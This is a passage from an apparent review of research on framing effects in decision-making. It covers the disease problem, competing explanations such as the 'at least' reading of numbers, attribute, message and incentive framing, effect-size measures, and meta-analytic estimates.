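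Even that version predicts no effect with complete descriptions, because the contrasts that favor the sure option compete with contrasts that favor the gamble. It does predict an effect in four of the other matched comparisons, but the differences in those four averaged about 10 points, compared with 14 in the five where it predicts none. Most of the groups had only about 60 people, so the gap between these averages could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the theory.

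### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

People may also read the numbers as minimums, while the experimenters mean exact amounts. Someone who says "I have $20 on me" may have $25 without lying. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the program might save more, so it is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, more might die under the program, so the gamble is better. On this account, which researchers call the lower-bounding hypothesis, people understand the two standard frames as describing different options.

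*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes how Mandel tested this in an experiment published in 2014. He gave people a version of the problem with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, then asked how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. Of these participants, 64% had interpreted it as "at least" that number, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had interpreted it as "at least". When other participants read complete descriptions, 24% interpreted the number as "at least" and 59% as "exactly", and the frame had no effect on choices.

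Mandel also told some people that there were only 200 vaccines. Most of them took "200 people will be saved" to mean at most 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. With 600 people at risk, both readings describe the same range of outcomes, so the framing effect should disappear. Jou, Shanteau and Harris had found in 1996 that it did disappear.

These results make the hypothesis plausible, but the link between readings and choices is weaker evidence than it looks. People reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Only 30% read the number as exact, which left few people in whom an effect could show up.

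Adding the word "exactly" to the sure option is a more direct test. Mandel also did this, with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved from 32 percentage points to 16. With groups of this size, the reduction was not statistically significant.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even when the options included the word "exactly". They also reported results from a yearly class exercise in which their colleague Uri Simonsohn used the word. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting exactly 400 die. Claus and Walch (2024) also found a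 significant effect with the German equivalent of "exactly".

But "exactly 200 people will be saved" still leaves out the other 400. "Exactly" removes the ambiguity about the number but keeps the mismatch between the frames, so fuzzy-trace theory and the explicated valence account both predict that the framing effect will persist. In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin instead trained people to fill in the missing information before choosing, and they too still found an effect. Reading "200" as "at least 200" therefore can't be the only cause, though it could add to the effect in people who read it that way.

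Claus and Walch's other results suggest that both the limits that words set and their tone matter. With the German for "at most", the framing effect reversed. This makes sense because a program that saves at most 200 people is worse than a gamble that saves 200 on average, and a program that kills at most 400 is better than one that kills 400 on average. The German for "up to" sets the same upper limit but left the effect in its usual direction, so people were not responding only to the limit.

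### Comparing the accounts

DeKay compared eight statistical models of the choices in his 2026 experiment: three versions of fuzzy-trace theory, four of the explicated valence account and one of the lower-bounding hypothesis. He ranked them by the Bayesian information criterion, which falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. The models had to predict the choices from the descriptions alone, with no separate adjustment for the frame. The rescaled valence model scored 7,527, the best version of fuzzy-trace theory 7,581 and the lower-bounding model 7,600.

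Differences of that size are large by the usual standards for this measure. The rescaled model was also the only one that left no significant framing effect unexplained. Every model predicted much of the variation between descriptions, which prospect theory can't do without further assumptions about missing information and about phrases such as "not saved".

The valence account and the "at least" account are closer than those scores suggest. When DeKay added a separate term for the frame, the two models scored nearly the same, 7,534.5 for lower-bounding and 7,535.9 for rescaled valence. In their simplest forms, the two accounts make identical predictions for all 18 pairs. Reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" raises the expected number of survivors and scores +1, the same as a positive description on the valence account. Reading "400 people will not be saved" as "at least 400"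 lowers the expected number and scores −1, the same as a negative description. A complete description scores 0 on both accounts. Choices between these options therefore can't show whether people respond to the tone of a description or read its number as a minimum.

The weights in the "at least" reading's own model are some evidence against it. An incomplete description of the gamble affected choices nearly twice as strongly as an incomplete description of the sure option. But when Mandel asked people how they understood the options, fewer gave "at least" readings for incomplete gambles than for incomplete sure options. If those readings drove the choices, the incomplete sure option should probably have had the larger weight.

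The rescaled model has had an easier test than its rivals. DeKay didn't preregister it, and he estimated its extra parameter from the same choices he used to rank the models, although he adjusted the score for this. When he applied the same estimate to the two samples from 2024, the model again outperformed every version of fuzzy-trace theory and left no framing effect to explain. This is encouraging, but he already knew those results when he devised the model.

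Completing the sure option also moved choices much more in the loss frame than in the gain frame, whereas all eight models predict shifts of about the same size. Adding "400 people are not saved" to the gain frame raised the share of people who gambled by only about 1 percentage point, from 23.8% to 25.0%, while adding "200 people do not die" to the loss frame lowered it by nearly 13 points, from 47.5% to 34.9%. The standard groups had only about 60 people each, so a new sample might not show the same imbalance.

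The model's central assumption is that "not saved" is much less negative than "none saved". DeKay inferred this from people's choices. A simpler check would be to ask people to rate the two phrases directly and see whether the ratings predict their choices.

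## Framing attributes, messages and incentives

Researchers study framing with the disease problem, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, but also with labels on packets of mince and leaflets urging drivers to wear seatbelts, which involve no gamble. By the 1990s their results conflicted. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that this was because researchers were running different experiments under one name. They sorted the experiments into risky-choice framing, attribute framing and goal framing (which many researchers call message framing).

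| Kind | What changes between versions | What researchers measure | Do both versions state the same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | The outcomes of a sure option and a gamble, worded as gains or losses | The share of people who gamble | Yes, if readers take the numbers as exact |
| Attribute framing | One feature of one thing, worded as a good or a bad percentage | How people rate the thing | Yes, because the two percentages add up to 100 |
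| Message framing | The reason for acting, worded as a benefit of doing it or a cost of not doing it | Whether people act, or say they will | Often not |

### One feature, two percentages

The standard example of attribute framing is ground beef. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked consumers to rate several qualities of beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the "lean" beef more favorably. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes Levin's earlier work on the same labels, in which people expected the "lean" beef to be less greasy, of higher quality and better tasting.

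Levin and Gaeth also let consumers taste the meat, and the gap between the labels shrank. They explained this with an averaging model, in which a rating is a weighted average of everything a person knows about the product, so the label matters less to people who know more. Suppose "lean" suggests a score of 7, "fat" suggests 5, and the meat itself tastes like a 6. People who see only the label would give ratings two points apart. If taste and label count equally, people who also taste the meat would give ratings of 6.5 and 5.5, half the original gap.

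To affect people's judgments, a frame has to describe something they care about. In *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997) let people taste chocolate that came in realistic packaging labeled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Only the women responded to the wording, and fat content mattered more to them than to the men.

These results are not evidence of loss aversion, because nobody in the experiments weighs a loss against a gain. Prospect theory also explains little about the beef result, since the consumer faces no risk. Levin and Gaeth attribute that result to the good associations of "lean" and the bad associations of "fat".

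Framing can have a large effect compared with that of the facts themselves. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016) gave students unfamiliar scientific claims, some with a note on how often later studies had confirmed the finding. One group read the percentage of attempts that had succeeded (9% to 84%), and the other read the matching percentage that had failed (91% to 16%). Because some claims were more believable than others, the experimenters compared each rating with the average rating the same claim received without a note.

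Students liked a claim better when more attempts had succeeded, but their attitudes depended more on whether the note mentioned successes or failures. Giving counts, such as 6 successes out of 10 attempts, weakened the effect of the wording on ratings. Counts did not weaken the effect in a later experiment, in which 662 students made choices instead of giving ratings.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, physicians and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, with outcomes described as either survival or mortality rates. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients lived through the treatment, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gave the number who had died by each point. In their 1986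 account of the study, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 18% preferred radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. The effect was as large among physicians as among patients.

The lung cancer experiment is hard to classify. The wording changes a percentage, as in attribute framing, but people choose between two risky treatments instead of rating one. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, counts it as risky-choice framing when a 70% chance of surviving surgery is reworded as a 30% chance of dying. But the lung cancer problem has no sure option like the one in the disease problem, because radiation patients also die within a few years. A cleaner test of attribute framing would describe one operation and ask people how good it sounds.

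### Pooling labels and moral dilemmas

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. It usually expresses each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In 2023, Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis on attribute framing, and it covered only food.

*The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food* (Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 25 articles published between 1987 and 2021. The overall effect favored positive wording (d = 0.47). The effect on attitudes was 0.82, which would put the average person in the positive frame above about 79% of the people in the negative frame. The effect on intentions, such as whether people planned to buy the food, was close to zero (0.05). The search found no studies of what people actually bought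 or ate.

The studies that measured attitudes differed in other ways from those that measured intentions, so together they don't quite show that a label changes what shoppers think but not what they plan to do. The frame appeared on product labels in a quarter of the attitude data and in none of the intention data. Half the attitude data came from the United States, compared with 11% of the intention data.

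The collection also mixes different kinds of comparison. Only five of the 25 articles clearly reword a fat percentage. Others compare the advantages of a food with its disadvantages, or the benefits of buying organic food with the losses from not buying it, which is closer to message framing. One compares the benefits of nanotechnology in food with its risks, which are different facts. Unsurprisingly, the results varied widely. Dolgopolova and colleagues attributed 98% of the variation between them to real differences between studies and the rest to chance.

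*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 109 articles with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. It included scenarios about harm, fairness, honesty, duty and a few other moral topics, provided that the positive and negative versions had the same expected value. A decision about surgery counted as moral only if the patient was somebody else.

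In experiments where each person saw one frame, the average effect was d = 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. The correction is uncertain, but because it cuts the estimate by more than half, the effect is much less secure than one would expect from a sample of 49,564 participants.

The 0.50 for moral scenarios and the 0.82 for food measure different things. McDonald and colleagues scored a result as positive if it followed the pattern of the disease problem, with more risk-taking when the wording was about losses. The 0.50 therefore describes how far people's willingness to take risks shifted, at least in the scenarios that involved risk, while the 0.82 describes how much better a food sounded.

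### Four ways to recommend a seatbelt

A persuasive message can talk about doing something or not doing it, and about a good result or a bad one. That gives four versions:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **If you wear a seatbelt** | you are more likely to survive a crash | you are less likely to die in a crash |
| **If you don't wear a seatbelt** | you are less likely to survive a crash | you are more likely to die in a crash |

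The top row is the positive (gain) frame, and the bottom row is the negative (loss) frame. Both sentences in the top row recommend the seatbelt by saying what it achieves, although one mentions death. An experimenter who compares sentences in the same column changes only the act. One who compares the top left with the bottom right changes both the act and the result, so can't tell which made the difference.

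The four sentences are equivalent only because surviving and dying are the only two possibilities. Most health messages involve a wider range of outcomes. One version of a sunscreen leaflet might describe younger-looking skin for users and another the risk of cancer for non-users, so readers of the two versions would learn different things. Even when both versions concern the same outcome, they may not be equivalent. "If you exercise, you will stay healthy" does not imply "if you don't exercise, you won't stay healthy", because some people are healthy without exercise. One claim follows from the other only if both are comparative, as in the table.

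Researchers define goal framing differently. Grüne-Yanoff defines it as changing the goal by which people judge outcomes, for example from maximizing wealth to avoiding unnecessary losses. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, use the more common definition, in which a message urges people to do something by describing either the advantages of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it. Following the 1998 review by Levin and colleagues, they report that stressing the disadvantages of not acting usually persuades more people.

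Loss aversion would explain that, if readers treat the consequences of not acting as a loss and the benefit of acting as a gain. But Kühberger cites several later meta-analyses that found tiny and mostly insignificant effects, including work by O'Keefe and Jensen in which the effect on persuasion was about d = 0.10. In a 2022 review of messages about sustainable consumption, twelve studies favored positive framing and ten favored negative framing.

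A small average effect might hide opposite effects for different behaviors. The psychologists Rothman and Salovey suggested in 1997 that the better frame depends on the behavior. Sunscreen is a safe way to stay healthy, so a message about its benefits should be more persuasive. A cancer scan might bring bad news, so people may see having one as a risk, and a message about losses should make them more willing to take it. O'Keefe and Jensen's results lean this way: messages about benefits were more persuasive for preventing disease, and messages about losses were more persuasive for detecting it. These findings concern different behaviors and fit Rothman and Salovey's prediction, although Dolgopolova and colleagues call them conflicting. The differences are too small to be of much practical use.

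Kühberger also describes a 2021 meta-analysis of 24 randomized trials of cancer messages. Loss-framed messages led somewhat more people to get checked in the short run, but the frame didn't change their attitudes or intentions. This makes the effect on behavior harder to trust, because wording that persuaded people to get checked would normally change their intentions too.

Sometimes a frame seems to work for a particular group. Gerend and Shepherd gave female college students a booklet about the human papillomavirus vaccine that described either the benefits of having it or the drawbacks of going without it. As Flusberg and colleagues recount, the version about drawbacks raised intentions to get vaccinated only among women who had several sexual partners and rarely used contraception, perhaps because the threat was more real to them. But the more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely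 it is that one will show an effect by chance. The students also reported only what they intended to do.

Dorison and colleagues (2022, *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*) ran a much larger test during the pandemic, with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that they could protect themselves and others by taking certain precautions, and the rest read that they could endanger themselves and others by not taking them. The loss-framed messages made people more anxious but had little or no effect on what they intended to do, which policies they supported or whether they looked for more information.

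The extra anxiety means that people noticed the difference in wording, even though it didn't persuade them. The null result still isn't strong evidence against loss aversion, because nobody knows whether the messages moved readers' reference points. By spring 2020 most readers had already heard the arguments for washing their hands, which may be why one more sentence didn't persuade them further.

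### Bonuses and deductions

Incentives are better for measuring loss aversion, because the experimenter can state the starting sum and make the final payments identical. For example, one worker is given $10, plus a $5 bonus for meeting a target, while another is given $15 but loses $5 for missing it. Both end up with $15 if they meet the target and $10 if they don't.

Suppose each worker takes the starting sum as the reference point, with a linear value function on each side of it and the usual λ of 2.25. The first worker can gain $5, and the second can lose $5. Losing $5 weighs as much as gaining $11.25, so the second worker should work harder, and an employer could get more than twice the incentive for the same money.

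Early results encouraged the hope that loss-framed contracts would raise productivity. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity*, pooled the experiments and found that deductions raised productivity by 0.16 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.33 in laboratory experiments but 0.02 in field experiments. Ferraro and Tracy thought this gap was more likely to arise because many laboratory experiments were too small and the successful ones were more likely to be published than because laboratories differ from workplaces. They found signs of publication bias in the laboratory results, and their own, better-designed laboratory experiment gave an effect of only 0.12. They detected the increase only among the workers who preferred the deduction contract, about a fifth of the total.

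Deductions might also tempt people to cheat. Several experiments had reported this effect, and several others had not found it. Zeif and Yechiam (2025) then ran seven studies with 3,803 online workers in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*. In the first, workers pressed the random-number button on their own computer's calculator and reported four numbers between 0 and 1. The bonus version added the average, in dollars, to a base of $0.20. The deduction version subtracted it from a base of $1.20. An honest worker with an average of 0.5 would receive $0.70 either way.

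Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average about 0.5 across a large group. Workers with a bonus reported 0.527 on average and workers with a deduction reported 0.477, so both groups misreported by nearly the same small amount in the direction that earned them more.

Workers facing a deduction had to report low numbers to earn more, which may have confused them. The third study avoided this possible confusion by asking only whether the average was above 0.5 and rewarding "above" in both versions. In that study, 58.7% said "above" for a $1 bonus and 63.2% to avoid a $1 penalty, a difference that chance could easily produce. Other studies used tasks in which effort mattered, because earlier experiments had tended to find more cheating in such tasks. Across all seven studies, the effect of the frame was d = 0.004. With so many workers, the studies would probably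 have detected even an effect of 0.1.

The null result is convincing for small sums, but it is weaker evidence about loss aversion than it seems. In the second study, Zeif and Yechiam also offered workers an even chance of winning or losing the amount they had just reported, and 80% accepted. People who are loss averse over such an amount should refuse. If these workers weren't loss averse, avoiding a deduction gave them no more reason to cheat than earning an equal gain. Larger stakes might be different. An earlier experiment by Cannito and colleagues found more cheating to avoid a €20 penalty than to win a €20 reward, and the reverse for €2. However, Zeif and Yechiam's test of stake size found no significant difference.

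More cheating under deductions would also have been ambiguous, because cheaters risk being caught and people can be risk seeking for losses without being loss averse.

### Frames that stress different considerations

The frames so far are all meant to be equivalence frames, which state the same information in different words, although some are not truly equivalent. Political scientists and communication researchers often use "frame" to mean an emphasis frame, which draws attention to particular considerations. For example, a speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Kühberger takes the distinction and the example from Druckman.

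Description invariance doesn't apply to emphasis frames, because they present different reasons to consider. A voter may support aid after reading about hungry families and have doubts after reading about the budget, but changing one's mind in response to a reason is not inconsistent. A change of mind between equivalence frames is at least initial evidence of inconsistency, because both frames describe the same facts, although a speaker's choice of words can itself be informative.

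Most framing studies use emphasis frames. Kühberger cites Borah's count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalence frames. Flusberg and colleagues define framing more broadly, as any change in the wording or content of a message that measurably affects thoughts, feelings or actions. This includes metaphors, group labels and grammar. That definition is reasonable for a review of how language influences people, but results it covers may have no bearing on description invariance.

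*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political framing experiments. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames. A typical experiment shows each participant only one frame, although newspaper readers usually see competing ones.

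A single figure for "the framing effect" would have to average all this, and an analyst would first have to decide which direction counts as positive. Researchers expect the good wording to raise ratings of beef, but they expect the bad wording to raise the share of people who gamble in the disease problem and the number who book a cancer scan after reading a message about it. The analyst can code each expected result as positive, but the average then measures how often and how strongly results went in the predicted direction, rather than any particular change in people.

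The average is also a poor predictor of the next experiment's result. For food, the average d of 0.47 lies between an effect of 0.82 on attitudes and one of 0.05 on intentions, and is far from both. Adding more studies of intentions would lower the average even if nobody's response to a label had changed. In his 1998 meta-analysis, Kühberger had already concluded that the studies differ so much that it is "impossible to speak of 'the framing effect'" (quoted in Grüne-Yanoff).

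## What pattern counts as a framing effect, and how large it is

Looking only at risky-choice framing makes studies easier to compare, but researchers can still disagree about whether the same answers to the disease problem show a framing effect. Even when they agree that there is one, they can state its size in several ways, which don't always rank results in the same order.

### A difference or a reversal

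In the 1981 experiment, most people chose the sure program in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. Framing can also change how many people choose each option without reversing the majority choice. In Kühberger's invented example, with 30 people in each frame, 10 choose the sure option in the gain frame and 3 choose it in the loss frame.

A researcher who compares the two frames will report a framing effect. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts are from those expected if the frame made no difference. Thirteen people chose the sure option, so the expected count is 6.5 in each frame. The observed counts of 10 and 3 give χ² = 4.81, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about 3% of the time.

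A researcher looking for a reversal will instead compare each frame with an even split. In the loss frame, 27 of 30 people gambled, far more than half (χ² = 19.2). A reversal would also require most people to take the sure option in the gain frame, but only a third did, so there was no reversal.

Kühberger leaves open whether such a result supports prospect theory. Description invariance rules out any effect of wording, so a reliable difference between randomly assigned groups counts against it, whichever option most people in each group choose. Prospect theory, as researchers usually apply it to this problem, also predicts which option people will choose in each frame. Kühberger's invented data would violate description invariance and contradict prospect theory's prediction for gains.

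An even split is a questionable standard for a reversal, though, because whether choices cross it also depends on how much people like gambling, regardless of wording. *The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects* reports that people from more collectivist cultures were more willing to gamble in the disease problem. The same wording effect could therefore reverse the majority in one country and not in another.

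The order of the options can also affect choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that people favored whichever option came first, in both frames. Most experimenters list the sure option first. If this adds the same few percentage points to the sure option's share in both frames, the difference between the frames doesn't change, but both shares shift relative to 50%.

Rejecting an even split also doesn't confirm prospect theory. Expected utility theory doesn't require an even split, and prospect theory has no account of error, so taken literally it predicts that everybody will choose the sure gain. In 1981, 72% did, which differs significantly from 100% as well as from 50%. Kühberger thinks researchers should derive predicted shares from competing theories and see which comes closest to the actual shares. Huizenga and colleagues did this in 2023 with four formal models of the framing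 effect and found that a mixture of the models described most people best.

Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, argue for the stricter standard. They imagine a large experiment in which 90% choose the sure option in the gain frame and 75% choose it in the loss frame. The difference could be statistically significant, yet most people in the loss frame would have done the opposite of what the theories predict. So they count a choice as "frame-consistent" if it is the sure option in the gain frame or the gamble in the loss frame.

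This measure has a flaw when each person sees only one frame. Someone who always takes the sure option counts as susceptible to framing if they are assigned to the gain frame. With groups of equal size, half of all choices would be frame-consistent even if the wording had no effect on anyone. In Mandel and Kapler's two experiments, people made more frame-consistent choices in the gain frame than in the loss frame, which is what a general dislike of risk would produce.

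### Percentage points, odds ratios, d and h

The simplest measure of size is the gap in percentage points. In the 1981 study it was 72 − 22 = 50 points. This measure is easy to understand, but a 15-point gap between 50% and 65% means something different from one between 84% and 99%, because at 99% almost nobody is left who could change their choice.

The odds ratio accounts for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of choosing the sure program were 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 in the gain frame and 0.22/0.78 = 0.28 in the loss frame. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 9.1, where 1 would mean no effect.

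Cohen's d was designed for measurements such as ratings, so a researcher who has only choices must convert them. A common method assumes that each person has an underlying preference of some strength and chooses the gamble when that preference passes a threshold. If these preferences follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic, then

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π.

For the 1981 data, this gives 2.21 × 0.551 = 1.22. Scoring the sure option as 1 and the gamble as 0, then calculating d in the ordinary way, gives 1.16. Two published values of d may therefore differ by a few hundredths only because they were calculated by different methods.

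Cohen's h compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂, directly:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

with the angles in radians. For 1981, it is 2.026 − 0.976 = 1.05. In DeKay's 2026 replication, 23.8% gambled in the standard gain frame and 47.5% in the standard loss frame, so h is 1.521 − 1.019 = 0.50, about half the original size.

The four measures do not always agree about which effect is larger:

| Result | Sure option, gain frame → loss frame | Gap in points | Odds ratio | d | h | Does the majority reverse? |
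|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1981 | 72% → 22% | 50 | 9.1 | 1.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| DeKay, 2026 | 76.2% → 52.5% | 24 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.50 | No |
| Kühberger's example | 33.3% → 10% | 23 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.59 | No |
| Mandel and Kapler's example | 90% → 75% | 15 | 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.40 | No |

DeKay's result and Kühberger's example have nearly the same gap, but the odds ratio is much larger in Kühberger's example because so few people there chose the sure loss. Mandel and Kapler's example has the smallest gap and the smallest h, but its d is slightly larger than DeKay's. A d of 0.61 would also describe a fall from 63% to 37%, which is a reversal, so readers can't tell from d alone whether the majority changed sides.

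h is useful because its margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of people, and hardly at all on the shares who gamble. An experimenter who takes one choice from each person needs about 15.7/h² people per frame for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level. That is about 15 people per frame for an effect as large as the original and 63 for one as large as DeKay's. When DeKay described both options completely, 25.0% and 34.9% of people gambled in the two frames, which makes h about 0.22 and the required number more than 320 per frame.

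An odds ratio can describe either a whole group or a given person, so a reader who compares odds ratios across papers needs to know which kind each paper reports. Those last two shares give an odds ratio of 1.61, but DeKay reported 1.84 for the same comparison. Both figures are correct. The 1.61 describes the whole group, while the 1.84 comes from a model in which each person has their own taste for gambling, and it describes the shift for a given person. Mixing people with different tastes moves the group's odds ratio closer to 1.

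### One frame each or both

Each person in the original disease experiment saw only one frame (a between-subjects design), so the results couldn't show whose choice the wording would change. A gap of 25 percentage points could mean that 25% of people would switch from the sure option to the gamble when outcomes are described as losses, and that nobody would switch the other way. It could also mean that 35% would switch to the gamble and 10% would switch to the sure option.

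In a within-subjects design, each person sees both frames, so the experimenter can count how many people switch their choice in each direction. This count can miss a framing effect if people notice that the two problems are equivalent and repeat their first answer.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), whose work Mandel and Kapler describe, used both designs to study need for cognition, the degree to which people enjoy effortful thinking, and the results depended on the design. People with a high need for cognition were as affected by the wording as others when they saw only one frame, but gave more consistent answers than others when they saw both. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that such people are better at noticing an inconsistency, but that the wording still influences them when they have nothing to compare it with.

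A longer delay between the two frames should make the match harder to spot. In a 2002 experiment, Levin and colleagues left a week between them and found no relation between need for cognition and framing. This result fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's explanation, although a null result can have many causes.

Experimenters can get some of the benefits of both designs by showing everyone both frames and choosing at random which comes first. They can treat the first answers as a between-subjects experiment, because participants haven't yet seen the other frame. Comparing each person's two answers then shows who changed their choice, but some people who didn't change may only be trying to be consistent.

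### Scoring a person's susceptibility

To study what kind of person is susceptible to framing, psychologists need a score for each individual. The best-known questionnaire is the Resistance to Framing scale, which Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published in 2007 as part of a larger test of decision-making. It has seven risky-choice problems and seven attribute-framing problems, each in a positive and a negative version. People answer on a six-point scale. In an investment problem, for example, 1 means they would definitely choose the sure option and 6 means they would definitely choose the gamble. A person's score is the average absolute difference between their answers to the two versions of each problem.

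Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022), in *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, gave the scale to 245 students in Bulgaria and 261 in North America. The students answered one version of every problem, spent about ten minutes on other questionnaires, and then answered the other version. Their answers usually changed little. The average difference between the two answers ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 points across the problems, out of a possible 5.

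If susceptibility to framing is a trait, people who respond strongly to the wording of one problem should tend to respond strongly to the wording of others. But few of the correlations between problems were above 0.10. The reliability of the total score, which is roughly the share of its variation that reflects something the problems have in common, was 0.46 in Bulgaria and 0.51 in North America, so about half the variation was noise. Splitting the scale into risky-choice and attribute problems did not help, as the reliability of each part was between 0.31 and 0.50.

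Reliability can be low even when the framing effect is strong. If a wording moved everyone by exactly one point, the average effect would be easy to detect, but the scores would not show who is more susceptible. Geiger and colleagues suggest that their students may have been too similar, and too resistant to framing, for the scale to distinguish between them. In the Bulgarian sample, the scale measured high susceptibility fairly precisely but low susceptibility poorly.

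Another problem with the scoring rule is that it ignores direction, so someone who answers carelessly will also seem susceptible to framing. Suppose a student moves two points toward the gamble when the first problem changes from gains to losses, and two points away from it when the second problem does. The student's average is 2, the same as for somebody who moved two points in the expected direction both times. If the researcher keeps the direction, the two movements cancel out and the student scores 0, the same as somebody whose answers never changed.

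Keeping the direction makes more sense in theory, because a framing effect has a predicted direction. But the psychologist Vincent Berthet found that ignoring it made scores on a similar scale more consistent. That doesn't necessarily make them better measures of framing, because people may also differ consistently in how erratic their answers are.

Berthet raised reliability from 0.15 to 0.74 by increasing the number of problems from four to eight and changing the story slightly between the two versions. For instance, an accident with a self-driving vehicle became one with a train. The different stories probably made the matching problems harder to recognize, though the extra problems would also have helped.

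Noise in the scores makes real relationships look weaker. If susceptibility has a true correlation of 0.5 with some perfectly measured ability, a framing scale with a reliability of 0.5 will show a correlation of only about 0.35. This may be one reason why research on thinking styles has been inconsistent. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* lists studies that link framing to need for cognition or open-minded thinking and others that find no link. It also notes that the studies define a framing effect differently, with some using the Resistance to Framing scale and others counting frame-consistent choices. Mandel and Kapler found that no measure of thinking style predicted frame-consistent choices among 190 students and 316 online workers, but a measure that labels half of unaffected people as susceptible would also hide a modest relationship.

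### Averages over many experiments

The evidence for group effects is much stronger. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average difference between frames of d = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018 and estimated the effect at 0.52 after correcting for publication bias. For studies published in 2016 alone, it was 0.56.

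Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate, which is odd because that bias should make published effects too large. Kühberger takes this as a sign that framing research has no publication bias. But methods for correcting bias often disagree, so one unexpected correction is weak evidence. Projects that report every result they collect give a safer estimate.

The Many Labs project was one of these. Its researchers gave the disease problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples from ten countries, and in 2014 they reported an effect of d = 0.60. If the two shares lie equally far from 50%, an effect of this size means a drop from about 63% choosing the sure option in one frame to about 37% in the other. The researchers included every sample whatever its outcome, so selective publication can't explain the result. The effect is real, but only about half as large as in the original experiment.

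An even larger data set comes from COVIDiSTRESS, an international survey that ran from March to May 2020. Im and Chen (2022) analyzed answers from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and reported h = 0.61. Kühberger compares this with the 0.60 from Many Labs and concludes that the effect is about 0.60. However, the Many Labs figure is a d, not an h. If the shares of people choosing the same option under the two frames are equally far from 50%, an h of 0.61 means about 65% against 35%, which is a d of about 0.69.

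*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports the same value, based on 88,181 people in 47 countries from the same survey. Both analyses use the same data set, so their agreement shows that the calculations are sound but is not a second replication.

The second analysis also tested whether the pandemic had made the effect larger. The researchers predicted that anxious people would pay more attention to wording, and the effect was larger than in Many Labs. Among Americans alone, it was 0.75 compared with 0.63. But stress explained very little of the difference. The overall log odds ratio was 1.24, and the effect was only about 0.03 larger for people one standard deviation more stressed than average. The survey recruited people through social media, and nearly three-quarters of them were women, so other differences between the samples may explain the rest.

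The size of the framing effect varied between countries. People in richer countries chose the sure option more often, but national income did not reliably predict how large the effect was.

The size of the effect also depends on the problem. In a 1999 meta-analysis of problems resembling the disease problem, Kühberger and colleagues found that 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the average effect ranged from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 depending on features of the task and the experiment. Payoff size can be one such feature. In a 2002 experiment by Kühberger and colleagues, people showed the usual framing effect for larger payoffs but took the gamble in both frames when the payoffs were small.

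A meta-analysis can't easily show why framing effects differ between experiments. Suppose experiments about money tend to find smaller effects than experiments about lives, but also tend to use small sums and show each person both frames. The smaller effects could then come from the topic, the sums or the design. Statistical adjustments can help separate these causes only if enough experiments combine the features in different ways. Many combinations are rare or missing because most researchers have copied the original problem's numbers.

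### Randomizing the features of the experiment

DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with what they called a metastudy. They divided one large experiment into many very small ones, each with a different combination of features, instead of collecting other researchers' experiments. This is the experiment in which they replaced human lives with money, animals or crops and tried 13 probabilities. According to Kühberger, they also multiplied basic amounts such as 600 lives or $15,000 by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10, wrote the probabilities as fractions, percentages or words, and varied the text layout.

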